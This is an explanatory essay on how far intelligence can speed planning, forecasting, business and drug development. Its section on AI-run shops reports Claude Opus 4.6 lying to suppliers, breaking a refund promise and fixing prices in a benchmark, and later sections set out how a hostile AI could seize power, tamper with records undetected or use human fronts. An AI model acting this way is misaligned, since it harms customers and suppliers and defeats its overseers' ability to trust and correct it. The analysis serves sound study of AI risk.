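### Cockshott's case for computer planning

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, argued in 1990 that computers were nearly ready to balance a national plan. His paper *Application of Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Economic Planning* describes a program that starts with target outputs and a stock of resources for each industry. The program finds the input that limits each industry, puts any surplus of its other inputs into a common pool, and gives resources from the pool to the industries furthest below target. It then shifts resources from industries doing better than average to those doing worse, and repeats the process until the gains become small.

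Because the program stores only the inputs that each product uses, the number of steps grows roughly as N log N for N products, much more slowly than N^3.5. The program balanced a simulated economy of about 3,700 industries in just over 320 seconds on a computer that performed fewer than a million arithmetic operations per second. Cockshott estimated that a million products would take 10 to 100 billion steps, which the fastest computers of the time could have done in about a minute.

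Cockshott also described the market as a slow computer, because a price change has its full effect only after factories have changed their output, which can take months or years. He contrasted this with a planner, who could go through thousands of rounds of adjustment on a computer before moving any steel.

Shalizi objects that Cockshott solved an easier problem. Cockshott's program requires someone to specify how much of everything to produce, and it assumes that each product has only one method of production. In the two-mill example, someone would have to specify which mill should make the thin tube, the choice that raised output by almost a third. Shalizi says that adding up a plan's inputs is only one step in finding the plan, and that treating it as the hard part is "preposterously optimistic".

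This criticism is slightly unfair, because Cockshott's program also shares out scarce resources. But Shalizi is right that the program doesn't choose between methods, and Cockshott says in a footnote to his paper that he was still working on this.

### A planner that beat a simulated market

*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, June 2026) compared a planner with simulated markets in artificial economies of 150 industries. It scored each on a loss, where lower is better, that combined eleven components such as unmet demand, inequality and corruption. Across ten economies, the average loss was 0.10 for the planner, 0.31 for an ordinary market, and 0.27 for a "meta-market" with smoother prices and more protection against shortages. The planner also won in every additional test.

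Fernández Salguero admits that the design favoured the planner. The simulation assigned 140 firms to the 150 industries at random, so on average about 59 industries (150 × (149/150)^140) had no firm. No new firm could enter, however high prices rose. The planner set output for every industry and received the full table of inputs, each industry's true capacity and a summary of local conditions. Its estimates of demand were off by only about 3%. The program also fixed the planner's violations of people's rights at zero.

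The simulation can't show whether planning would beat a real market, because it gave the planner most of the knowledge that Hayek said a planner would lack, and no manager in the main comparison could lie about capacity. A separate test did include false reports, but its penalties were so heavy that managers hardly ever gained by lying. The simulation does support Cockshott on computing speed, since solving the basic input-output equations for 2,600 industries took less than a hundredth of a second.

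### Limits for a superintelligent planner

Computation would probably not limit a superintelligence for long. It could design better algorithms, build more computers and accept a very good plan instead of an optimal one. It would still have to simplify, because any planning problem can be made larger by adding more places, dates and product varieties. But it could choose its simplifications far better than the Soviet officials who set production targets for tubes in tonnes.

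Better monitoring could reduce dishonest reporting. *Optimizing things in the USSR* suggests that tracking devices, sensors and cameras might one day give planners reliable data. A camera at the gate of factory no. 255 could have exposed the missing tanks within days. Unused capacity is harder to detect, because a camera shows only what a factory is doing. A superintelligence that understood the machines might work out their capacity from their design and electricity use, or it might run the factory with robots and not need the manager's reports. It could also place a copy of itself at every site, and the copies could exchange far more information than a price contains. Until it had such equipment, it would depend on people who might have good reasons to deceive it.

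Preferences are a more lasting limit for a planner that wants to satisfy them. Every plan needs relative values for different goods, such as how many towels are worth one coat. An AI could infer many of these values from what people buy. But people often misjudge what they will like, and may have no preference about things they have never tried. Shalizi therefore thinks any plan needs continuing feedback about what sells. A superintelligence could speed this up by offering a thousand coat designs in a thousand towns at once, but people would still need a winter to find out whether a coat was warm enough. If people wanted incompatible things, knowing more about their wishes would not settle whose should count.

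New production methods also need trials. The Soviet economy stayed focused on steel, coal and cement while Western countries moved into plastics and microelectronics, partly because neither planners nor factories had much reason to invent new products. A superintelligence could invent many methods itself and reject most of the bad ones by calculation. It might have to build pilot plants for the remaining methods to learn how much each process yields or how often it breaks down. It would need fewer trials, but each one would still take time.

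A superintelligence's goal determines how much the need to learn people's preferences would slow it. One whose only goal was to build as many solar panels as possible would not need to find out what people wanted, though it would still have to test its factories. Companies are in a similar position, because profit gives them a simple measure of success. Shalizi sees this as one reason planning works inside companies even though nobody knows how to plan a whole economy.

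## Long-range strategy, forecasting contests and AI-run businesses

Companies can judge a plan by its profit, but after a big decision they may wait years for the figures. A carmaker that builds a battery factory this year will not soon learn whether it chose the right kind of battery. In November 2022 the computer scientists Barak and Edelman argued that superior intelligence gives little advantage in such decisions, because the world is too unpredictable over such long periods. They were answering the fear that a superintelligent AI with its own goals would outplan humanity and take control. If they are right, slow feedback gives people some protection against such an AI.

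### Engineers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman call work short-term if people can judge the product on its own merits, as they can with a program, a painting or a design for a bridge. Engineers can test the design's strength before anyone builds the bridge, even though it may have to stand for a century. Work is long-term if nobody can judge it with confidence until someone has carried it out, as with most strategies for companies and countries. The line between short-term and long-term work isn't sharp. One reader pointed out that mathematicians couldn't tell how useful Richard Hamilton's outline for proving the Poincaré conjecture would be until Grigori Perelman turned it into a proof.

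Barak and Edelman accept that AI will overtake people at a lot of short-term work, including software engineering and parts of science, but they point out that people will then have those AIs as tools. They therefore think the contest that matters is between people helped by short-term AI and an AI that makes its own long-range plans. They imagine two companies, one with AI engineers and advisers under a human chief executive, and the other run entirely by AI.

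An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share. A human executive can follow the reasoning, make the decision and check the market share later. An AI chief executive would choose a whole strategy that it could not explain briefly, much as a chess engine may give up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The company would benefit only by following the strategy to the end, so its board would have to trust the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt that boards would do this and see almost no evidence that such strategies work outside games.

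Their main reason is that business and politics are chaotic, like the weather, and become unpredictable after some time. Beyond that point, the best forecast is a simple one that anybody can make. A commenter refined this argument, saying that extra intelligence helps most at medium range, because everyone does well at short range and nobody can at long range.

Barak and Edelman also expect long-range planning to be hard to train. If each step of a plan has a 1% chance of leading to a dead end, about 37% of attempts will survive 100 steps, but only about 4 in 100,000 will survive 1,000. A model rewarded only at the end of a 1,000-step plan would almost never succeed, so it would have very little to learn from. A company also can't return to an earlier point and try a different decision, as a chess program can.

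Developers could partly get around this problem. An AI running 10,000 small shops would gain more than 800 years of shopkeeping experience in a month, and it could also study the records of companies that no longer exist. It would still have to wait ten years to see the result of a new ten-year plan.

### The Swedish test scores

Barak and Edelman argue that if quick thinking were the key to leadership, chief executives and politicians would score in the top 0.1% on cognitive tests, about three standard deviations above the mean. They check this against figures that the economist Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues compiled from the Swedish army's entrance tests for men.

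| Occupation | Average score (standard deviations above the mean) | Average annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Heads of firms with 10–24 employees | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Heads of firms with 25–249 employees | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 1.2 | 640,000 |

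Doctors score higher on these tests than the heads of large firms but earn a third as much. Barak and Edelman conclude that the tests don't measure most of the qualities that make someone a good leader. They find it implausible that companies paying so much would fail to hire clever enough executives.

The test's highest score is only two standard deviations above the mean, so it could not have shown an average of three. This matters little, because the executives scored far below the maximum. How each group is selected matters more. Medical schools choose students largely by their grades, so doctors are bound to score well. Companies choose executives for many qualities, such as confidence, contacts, experience and willingness to work eighty hours a week, and few people have all of them.

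A simple model shows how much this can lower the average. Suppose companies pick the top one in a thousand people on an overall score, which has a correlation of 0.25 with cognitive ability. Those people will average about 3.37 standard deviations above the mean on the overall score, but only 0.25 × 3.37, or 0.84, in cognitive ability. That is almost exactly the Swedish figure for large firms. The model produces it without diminishing returns, since each extra standard deviation of ability adds the same amount to the overall score.

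The Swedish averages therefore can't show whether the returns diminish. They suggest that other qualities matter a great deal, which would be a problem for a brilliant AI that lacked them. An AI might have them too, since its developers don't have to choose between good judgement and persuasiveness. In the table, the heads of larger firms also have higher scores, which is some evidence that ability still helps. The figures cover only people within or near the normal human range, so they are little guide to a mind far outside it.

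### Replies to the essay

One commenter doubted that any human could be close to the best possible chief executive, if only because people read so slowly. The head of Amazon might read 1,000 pages of reports in a day, nearly all of them other people's summaries. An AI could take in the raw records of every customer and department, which the commenter estimated at about 30 million times as much information.

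Barak and Edelman's short-term AIs could do this reading and report to a human, but the commenter thought this only moves the problem. If a person still has to combine the reports into a strategy, that person's limits hold the company back. If the reports already determine the strategy, the person has nothing left to decide, and the company has built a long-term AI out of short-term parts. The person could keep a veto, but using it would mean overruling advice they could not fully check.

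Another commenter objected to the comparison with chaos. The atmosphere soon loses all trace of today's weather, whereas money, knowledge and machines accumulate. If two companies start the same size and one grows by 10% a year while the other grows by 5%, the first will be about four times as large after 30 years, even if neither can predict recessions. Barak answered that a simple rule can forecast such a trend and that the rest is noise. But a planner wants to get onto a better trend, which is different from forecasting the present one.

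Some participants in the discussion also raised trust, suggesting that people might prefer to deal with a company that has a human in charge, and that this preference could outweigh a small advantage in planning. Others replied that an AI could use a human as a front, and would easily find volunteers if it made them rich.

### The 2026 forecasting contests

The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. The questions cover things like how many cars Tesla will deliver in a quarter or whether a company will file to go public. *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the rules for early 2026. The professionals had three days for each question and could discuss it with one another, while the bots had only the last hour and a half and could not see the professionals' forecasts. The organisers combined each team's answers,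 usually by taking the median.

The score compares the probabilities that the two teams gave to what actually happened:

score = 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability)

If the bots gave an event a 60% chance, the professionals gave it 66%, and it happened, the bots' score is 100 × ln(0.60/0.66), or about −9.5. A score of zero means the bots and the professionals tied.

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the bots averaged −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in the summer. This means they went from giving the actual outcomes roughly 18% less probability than the professionals did to giving them roughly 0.3% less. The summer gap was far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. Adding more bots made the team worse, and all 274 together scored −12.08.

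AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and bots. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot was in first place in late August and that AI held five of the top ten places. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that the best language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. AI systems ultimately finished first and second, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (October 2026).

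Another test, ForecastBench, compares AI with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier forecasting tournaments. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. The superforecasters had last made predictions for the benchmark in 2024, so the comparison depends on estimating how they would have done since. *Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the result. It reports that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients, though the sample is small.

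Part of ForecastBench uses questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events and the price works as a forecast. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that 442 of the forecasters tested had scored worse than they would have by copying the market price they were given, and that none had reliably beaten it. Market prices may be close to the best possible forecasts, or most of these forecasters may have moved away from the price for bad reasons.

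### Why a tie does not show a ceiling

Contest scores can't show that machines and people have reached the limit of what anyone can predict, even if the two tie despite thinking in quite different ways. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post by the blogger Scott Alexander, explains that the share of correct forecasts depends on how hard the questions are, so people can only rank forecasters against one another.

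The mathematics makes the problem clear. Let p be the best probability that anyone could give an event from the information available at the time, and let q be the probability that a forecaster gives. The forecaster's expected logarithmic score is

p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) = −H(p) − D(p‖q)

H(p) is the uncertainty that even the best possible forecaster would have. D(p‖q) is how far a forecaster who predicts q falls short of that best, and it is zero only if q equals p. Subtracting one team's score from the other's cancels H(p) and leaves the difference between their shortfalls. If the teams tie, their shortfalls are equal on average, but both could be zero or both could be large.

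If both teams gave 60% to events that a better forecaster could have put at 95%, they would tie, and the better forecaster would beat each of them by an average of 33 points a question. Chess had a similar tie in 2002, when the world champion Vladimir Kramnik drew an eight-game match with the program Deep Fritz, 4–4. Engines have since become far stronger than any human. The bots' scores against the professionals also rose by almost 20 points in a year, so a tie could be a point the bots pass as they improve.

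The evidence for a ceiling would be better if a series of much stronger models, built in different ways and with access to more data, all stopped at the same score. The change from spring to summer 2026 was too small to show whether the bots were still improving. The Forecasting Research Institute thinks AI may go on to exceed superforecasters on its benchmark.

### Forecasting years ahead

These contests are a weak test of the horizon argument because most of the questions resolve within weeks or months. Research on longer forecasts is older and covers only human forecasters. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose tournaments identified the first superforecasters, collected predictions from political experts over two decades. In *Superforecasting* (2015), Tetlock and Dan Gardner write that the experts' accuracy fell towards chance on questions about five years ahead.

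But some things stay predictable for much longer. In *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (2023), Tetlock and colleagues scored forecasts from 1988 and 1997 that looked up to 25 years ahead. Specialists did better than generalists at predicting which countries would get nuclear weapons, but not at predicting which borders would change. Accuracy also fell faster on topics where expertise had not helped even with short-range forecasts. So how far ahead anyone can predict politics depends on the question, and a superintelligence might predict much further ahead than people on some questions and no further on others.

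A strategist also needs to predict what will happen *if* the company or country does something, and AI has been weaker at these conditional forecasts. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AIs on them about a year earlier, the AIs did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. The institute's experts thought that AI had probably improved since then but was still behind the top superforecasters.

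Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead. Companies that hire a rescue specialist may go bankrupt more often than others, but only because they were already in trouble. Choosing a strategy requires knowing what the decision itself would change. The institute is studying this with the computer strategy game Freeciv because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and compare the outcomes, which historians and chief executives have never been able to do with real events.

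### AI-run shops

In March 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI by giving it businesses to run, put Claude in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop consisted of a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payments. Claude chose the stock, set the prices and answered customers on the office's messaging system. Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves and played the part of the wholesaler.

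Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop run by Claude whose value fell from $1,000 to less than $800 in about a month. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claude only said it would keep the request in mind. It bought tungsten cubes, which had become an office joke, and sold them for less than it had paid. It also gave a 25% discount to Anthropic employees, who were nearly all its customers. When someone pointed this out, Claude announced that it would end the discounts, but it was offering them again within days.

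Newer versions of Claude did much better, and by the end of 2025 the business had few loss-making weeks. Anthropic attributed much of the improvement to better tools and procedures, such as a stock list showing what each item had cost and a rule that Claude check prices and delivery times before making an offer. An AI chief executive, added to supervise the shopkeeper, helped much less. It approved customers' requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. This fits Barak and Edelman's preference for AI in lower-level jobs, though the supervisor was the same kind of model as the shopkeeper and had the same weaknesses.

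Determined customers could still ruin the business. When *The Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine in its newsroom, reporters talked it into giving away its stock, including a PlayStation 5, leaving it more than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs also runs a simulated version of the job to compare models under the same conditions. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson gave each model $500 and a vending machine with a $2 daily fee. The model had to find suppliers, order by email, restock and set prices, while a program simulated customers who responded to price, season and weather. Claude 3.5 Sonnet finished with an average of $2,218, compared with $844 for a person who tried the task once, but its worst run ended with $476, less than it started with.

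In the bad runs, a model often assumed that an order had arrived when it hadn't, sent someone to stock the machine, and reacted strangely when that failed. In one, Claude decided to close the business, and when the daily fee continued, it tried to report the charge to the FBI as a crime. The failures had little to do with how full the model's memory was.

A harder version covers a full simulated year, with suppliers who overcharge or go out of business and customers who demand refunds. Gemini 3 Pro led in November 2025 with a final balance of about $5,500, and Claude Opus 4.6 raised the record to about $8,000 in February 2026. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000, which suggests that both models were still well below any limit set by the task. Much stronger models have come out since February, so these scores are a poor guide to what AI can do now.

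Some of Opus 4.6's profit came from cheating. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its balance. It promised a customer a refund and then decided not to pay it, lied to suppliers, and, in a version with several competing machines, arranged to fix prices with its rivals. In a real business, cheated customers might stay away and regulators might investigate, but that feedback could take years to arrive, so a one-year bank balance is only a proxy for the company's health.

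### Missing feedback or poor use of it

Most of these mistakes came from poor use of feedback. Claude knew about the $100 offer, customers told it about the discounts, and the simulated shopkeepers could have checked whether a delivery had arrived. A much better planner running the same shop with the same messages would have avoided nearly all of these losses.

The tungsten cubes are a less clear case. Claude could have looked up their cost before setting a price, but it did better once the stock list showed the cost. The list made up for a weakness in Claude's planning and provided hardly any information that Claude could not have found itself. People often benefit from the same kind of help, which is why pilots use checklists.

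Feedback was missing for only a few questions, such as whether customers would like a product nobody had sold them before, and even then the answer came within days. The shops are therefore a good test of whether AI can keep a business in order for a year, but a weak test of Barak and Edelman's claim, which is about decisions that nobody can judge for years. An AI could earn the full $63,000 and still be no better than a person at deciding which kind of battery factory to build.

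### Whether slow feedback protects people from a hostile AI

Barak thinks a deceptive AI without exceptional long-range planning would be one more power-seeker in a world that already has many. People would have their own AI tools, which Barak and Edelman hope could make important computer systems much harder to attack.

Several commenters replied that an AI could be dangerous without planning far ahead. If it was no better than people at ten-year strategy, it would choose simpler plans that relied on its advantages, such as hacking and engineering. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* makes a similar point with blocked chess positions. Stockfish evaluates some of these drawn positions as winning because it cannot search far enough ahead, but it still beats every human player.

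A hostile AI could also save time by using existing banks, renting computers and hiring trained chemists instead of building all of this itself. Many steps towards power, such as earning money or gaining access to more computers, are useful in almost any future, so the AI could take them without forecasting which one will happen. It would also often see the results quickly, such as whether a password works.

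Correcting mistakes along the way makes a large difference. If a plan has ten steps, each with a 90% chance of success, it succeeds about 35% of the time without correction (0.9^10). If the AI can notice a failed step and try it once more, each step succeeds 99% of the time and the plan about 90%. But if people detect half of the failures and stop the AI when they do, each step succeeds 94.5% of the time (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9) and the plan about 57%. In this model, catching failures early makes people safer, even though the future is no harder to predict.

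People depend on feedback too. If an AI tampers with its records and its developers find out six months later, they have spent six months trusting false information. One commenter warned that if developers then train the AI not to tamper, they may end up with one that tampers only in ways that take even longer to discover. In that case, slow feedback helps the AI more than it helps the people supervising it.

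An open attempt to seize power would be much harder to correct along the way, and a hostile AI that failed might not get a second attempt. It could simulate how governments and armies would react, but it would have few chances to check the simulations without revealing its intentions. That uncertainty might deter an AI with a lot to lose, but it would be much less likely to deter one that expected its developers to replace it soon.

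## Drug development and laboratory experiments

A new drug usually takes about ten years to get from its first human test to approval. Part of the delay comes from poor choices, because most drugs that companies test in people are ineffective or unsafe. A better planner could avoid testing many of those drugs. But even a drug that works has to spend time in patients' bodies before anyone can see its effects.

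### From idea to approval

Drug development usually starts with a target, most often a protein that seems to contribute to a disease. Chemists look for a compound that acts on the target, then adjust it until it is strong enough, reaches the right organ and lasts long enough in the body. Researchers test the resulting compound, called a preclinical candidate, for harmful effects in animals before human trials begin. Phase 1 trials test safety, usually in a few dozen healthy volunteers. Phase 2 trials test for a benefit in up to a few hundred patients and help doctors choose the dose. Phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, often in thousands of patients. A regulator then decides whether the company may sell the drug.

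The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American industry group, calculated how long drugs spent in each stage of development between 2011 and 2020 and how many passed each stage.

| Stage | Average time | Drugs that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | 52% |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | 29% |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | 58% |
| Regulator's review | 1.3 years | 91% |

Multiplying the success rates shows that about 8% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market. The four stages take 10.5 years in total. Before human trials, getting from a target to a candidate typically takes another 3 to 5 years, according to the review *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, and animal tests add about a year.

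The steps in drug development are mostly serial. Doctors need a safe dose from phase 1 before they can treat patients in phase 2, and a company needs the phase 2 results to decide whether a large trial is worth the cost. Within a stage, a hundred patients can take the drug at the same time, and a company with enough money can test fifty drugs side by side. The company would then have more drugs after ten years of development, but it would not have the first one any sooner.

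Drugs are most likely to fail in phase 2, which is usually the first real test of whether acting on the target helps patients. These failures happen largely because of gaps in the developers' knowledge. If a superintelligence could choose only drugs that would succeed in trials, the same number of trials would produce about 13 times as many drugs, but each drug would still take 10.5 years unless the trials also became faster.

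### Moderna's vaccine

Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine went through human trials in nine months. The vaccine contains messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Cells use it to make the spike protein found on the coronavirus's surface, and the immune system learns to recognise the spike. Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020, and Moderna and the US National Institutes of Health finalised the design two days later.

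| Date in 2020 | Days after the design | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | 25 | Moderna finishes the first batch for human trials |
| 16 March | 63 | The first volunteer receives a dose |
| 27 July | 196 | Phase 3 begins |
| 16 November | 308 | First phase 3 results: 90 cases with placebo, 5 with the vaccine |
| 18 December | 340 | The US regulator authorises emergency use |

Designing Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine took two days, while making, testing and authorising it took 340. By Amdahl's law, designing it instantly would have shortened the project by less than 1%. The two-day design also depended on years of earlier experiments. By 2017, researchers studying related coronaviruses had found that two small changes hold the spike protein in the shape the immune system needs to recognise. The company had also tested other messenger RNA vaccines in people.

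Moderna saved time on its COVID-19 vaccine by overlapping steps that companies normally take in sequence. It started phase 2 before phase 1 had finished and made doses before anyone knew whether they worked. The slowest part was phase 3, in which half of about 30,000 volunteers received a placebo. The two doses were 28 days apart, and the main analysis counted only cases that began at least 14 days after the second, so each volunteer took 42 days to start providing evidence for it. The researchers then had to wait for volunteers to catch the disease.

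More volunteers would have shortened the wait for enough cases. Suppose one unvaccinated volunteer in 10,000 falls ill each day. A placebo group of 15,000 would then have 1.5 cases a day and take 100 days to reach 150, while a group of 150,000 would take 10 days. But more volunteers would not have shortened the 42 days. The regulator also wanted at least two months of safety data after the second dose for half of the volunteers.

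Amodei thinks the COVID-19 vaccines should arguably have been approved in about two months instead of nine. Even a superintelligence would find that hard with the same two doses. If cases counted only from 42 days after the first injection, less than three weeks would remain to collect them and review the results. Researchers could save time by deliberately infecting vaccinated volunteers, as a British team first did with unvaccinated volunteers in 2021, or regulators could accept weaker evidence. Both are decisions about acceptable risk, so a planner would have to persuade people to allow them.

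### Rentosertib

Most drugs are harder to design than a messenger RNA vaccine, so AI can save more time at the start of development. The most advanced example of a drug from generative AI is rentosertib, Insilico Medicine's treatment for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* describes how Insilico used AI to choose the target, a protein called TNIK, and to design a molecule that blocks it. Going from target to candidate took about 18 months. A phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people then found the drug tolerable.

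*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the phase 2a trial, in which 71 patients received either a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. The trial mainly tested safety but also measured how much air patients could breathe out after a full breath. The 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day gained 98.4 ml on average, while the 17 on placebo lost 20.3 ml. The smallest change that matters to patients is about 80 ml.

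With so few patients, the size of the benefit is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, the range of averages reasonably compatible with the data, was 10.9 to 185.9 ml for the 60 mg group and −116.1 to 75.6 ml for placebo. Combining the two gives a rough interval for the difference of slightly below zero to about 245 ml. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) reports that the quality-of-life results were largely inconclusive.

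Early signs of benefit often disappear. Recursion, another company that uses AI, found a possible treatment for a disease of the brain's blood vessels by analysing images of cells. Brain scans in a 62-patient trial showed possible signs of benefit after a year, but longer follow-up did not confirm them, and Recursion dropped the drug in May 2025.

Insilico Medicine (2026) announced on 9 September that the first patient in the phase 3 trial had received a dose. The company aims to enrol 320 patients at about 50 sites and treat each patient for 52 weeks, according to *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026). It expects to enrol the last patient in November 2028, see results in December 2029 and receive approval in September 2030. Alex Zhavoronkov, the chief executive, says that once a candidate exists, "you're moving with the speed of traffic".

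Insilico identified the target at the end of 2019, so the whole process will take almost 11 years if the plan holds. The AI-assisted design took about 1.5 of those years, compared with the usual 3 to 5, so AI saved 1.5 to 3.5 years.

Finding patients will take about 26 months, more than twice as long as each patient's treatment. At 50 sites, that is one new patient per site every four months. Phase 2a had a similar delay. *Preliminary Phase 2a readout for a novel drug* reports that it ran from April 2023 to August 2024, even though each patient took the drug for only 12 weeks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that AI could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable patients. If Insilico could enrol everyone in three months, phase 3 would finish almost two years sooner.

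The 52 weeks would be harder to shorten. The trial's main measure is how much lung capacity patients lose per year, according to Respiratory Therapy, and the disease progresses slowly. A superintelligence might find an earlier sign that the lungs were healing, but someone would first have to show that the sign was reliable.

### How AlphaFold replaced experiments

AI has sped up design, and in one part of biology, the study of protein shapes, its predictions now often replace measurements too. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. To find the shape, researchers traditionally had to purify the protein, crystallize it and fire X-rays at it, which could take months or years. AlphaFold can usually predict the shape in minutes or hours.

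AlphaFold starts with the protein's amino acid sequence and looks up similar sequences from other species. If two positions far apart in the chain tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded protein, because a change at one has to fit a change at the other. A neural network combines these clues with patterns it learned from known structures, then predicts the position of every atom and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is. In a 2020 contest to predict the shapes of proteins that laboratories had measured but not yet published, AlphaFold's typical error was about the width of an atom.

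The program learned from about 170,000 structures in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that laboratories have been filling since 1971. At a common estimate of $100,000 per structure, replacing them would cost about $17 billion. No neural network design would have worked without any structures to learn from, though a much better designer might have needed fewer.

Protein folding also suited AI unusually well. Every entry in the archive recorded the same kind of result in the same format, and contests gave developers a reliable test of their programs. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that AI breakthroughs in science have clustered in fields with good existing data, such as structural biology. There is much less data on how drugs affect patients. American regulators have approved only about 2,000 distinct drugs, and companies often publish little about the ones that failed.

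Kohli (2026), in *Unlocking Scientific Intuition & Reasoning at Digital Speed*, calls protein folding a "root node" problem, meaning that solving it allows progress on many others. Knowing a protein's shape can help a chemist design a molecule to fit it, but it doesn't show how blocking the protein will affect a patient. McCarty, in *Levers for Biological Progress*, reports that when scientists removed the gene for an important protein called Akt1 from mice, about 40% died as newborns. The rest survived and looked normal, probably because related proteins partly compensated for its absence.

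### Predicting what will help patients

Before human trials, researchers test compounds on models of a disease, such as cells in a dish or mice with an artificial version of the illness. In 2016 Jack Scannell and Jim Bosley published *When Quality Beats Quantity*, a paper on how much the quality of these models matters. They wanted to explain why the number of new drugs per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years between 1950 and 2010, even though chemists had learned to make and test compounds far more quickly.

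Scannell and Bosley expressed predictive validity as the correlation between compounds' results in an experimental model and their effects in patients, where 1 is perfect prediction and 0 is none. They calculated that when good drugs are rare, raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing ten or even a hundred times as many compounds.

A simplified version of the calculation shows why. Suppose that scores in the laboratory and effects in patients both follow a bell curve, and that a company develops whichever compound scores best in the laboratory. Its expected effect in patients is

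expected effect = ρ × laboratory score

where ρ is the correlation and both quantities are in standard deviations above the average compound. The best of 1,000 compounds will score about 3.24 in the laboratory, and the best of 10,000 about 3.85. With a correlation of 0.5, testing ten times as many compounds raises the expected effect from 1.62 to 1.93. Keeping to 1,000 compounds and raising the correlation to 0.6 gives 1.94.

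Scannell and Bosley suggest that the drug industry may have used up its best disease models. A model that predicts well leads to good drugs, and researchers then move on to diseases such as Alzheimer's, for which the models are poor. Faster testing with poor models mostly finds more compounds that work in mice but not in people.

A superintelligence might work out from existing data why a drug that helps mice fails in people, and could then predict much better which drugs will work. Checking the improvement would take longer, because researchers would need patient results for nearly 400 compounds to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a correlation of 0.6 between predictions and results from one of 0.5. Past trials could supply some of these results, but researchers would have to run new trials if few drugs for the disease had been tested in patients.

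The same problem affects attempts to shorten trials by measuring a proxy that changes sooner than the disease. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because survivors with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. An American trial called CAST tested two of these drugs against a placebo. In preliminary results published in 1989, 7.7% of patients on the drugs had died within about ten months, compared with 3.0% on placebo. The drugs improved the proxy but killed patients, and researchers could detect this harm only by counting deaths.

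### Luuk's model of a smarter experimenter

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, uses a simple model to estimate how much faster a more intelligent researcher would make discoveries. Luuk, who works at the drug company Pfizer, treats intelligence as skill in choosing what to test. An agent with intelligence b picks the best available test with probability b, and otherwise picks at random. If a share r of the tests is productive, the chance of picking a productive one is

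b + (1 − b)r

Suppose one test in 20 is productive, so r is 0.05. An agent with b = 0.9 picks a productive test with probability 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.905. For an agent with b = 0.1, the probability is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.145. The smarter agent is about 6.2 times faster. It has no advantage if every test is productive, and its advantage grows as productive tests become rarer, but never exceeds 0.9/0.1, or nine times.

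Luuk also ran simulations in which an agent starts with a little knowledge, faces 100 real hypotheses and 900 useless ones, and can test some hypotheses only after confirming others. A test takes 1 unit of time in the digital domain and 100 in the physical domain. The table gives the average time each agent took to make every discovery it could make.

| Intelligence (b) | Digital domain | Physical domain |
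|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90.3 | 8,753 |
| 0.9 | 10.5 | 979 |
| 1 (always picks the best test) | 9.4 | 902 |

Being smarter helped by a factor of about nine in both domains. But even the perfect chooser needed 902 units in the physical domain, compared with 9.4 in the digital one, because it still had to run about nine tests in a row.

Mandatory approvals reduced the smarter agent's speed advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. When Luuk made ten key steps in the digital domain take 20 times as long, the time for the smarter agent (b = 0.9) rose from 10.5 to 51.5, while the time for the other agent (b = 0.1) rose from 90.3 to 146. The smarter agent wasted so little time on bad tests that the approvals made up most of its total time. Luuk concludes that governments should control what AI systems can do and which dangerous knowledge they can reach, rather than concentrate on limiting their intelligence.

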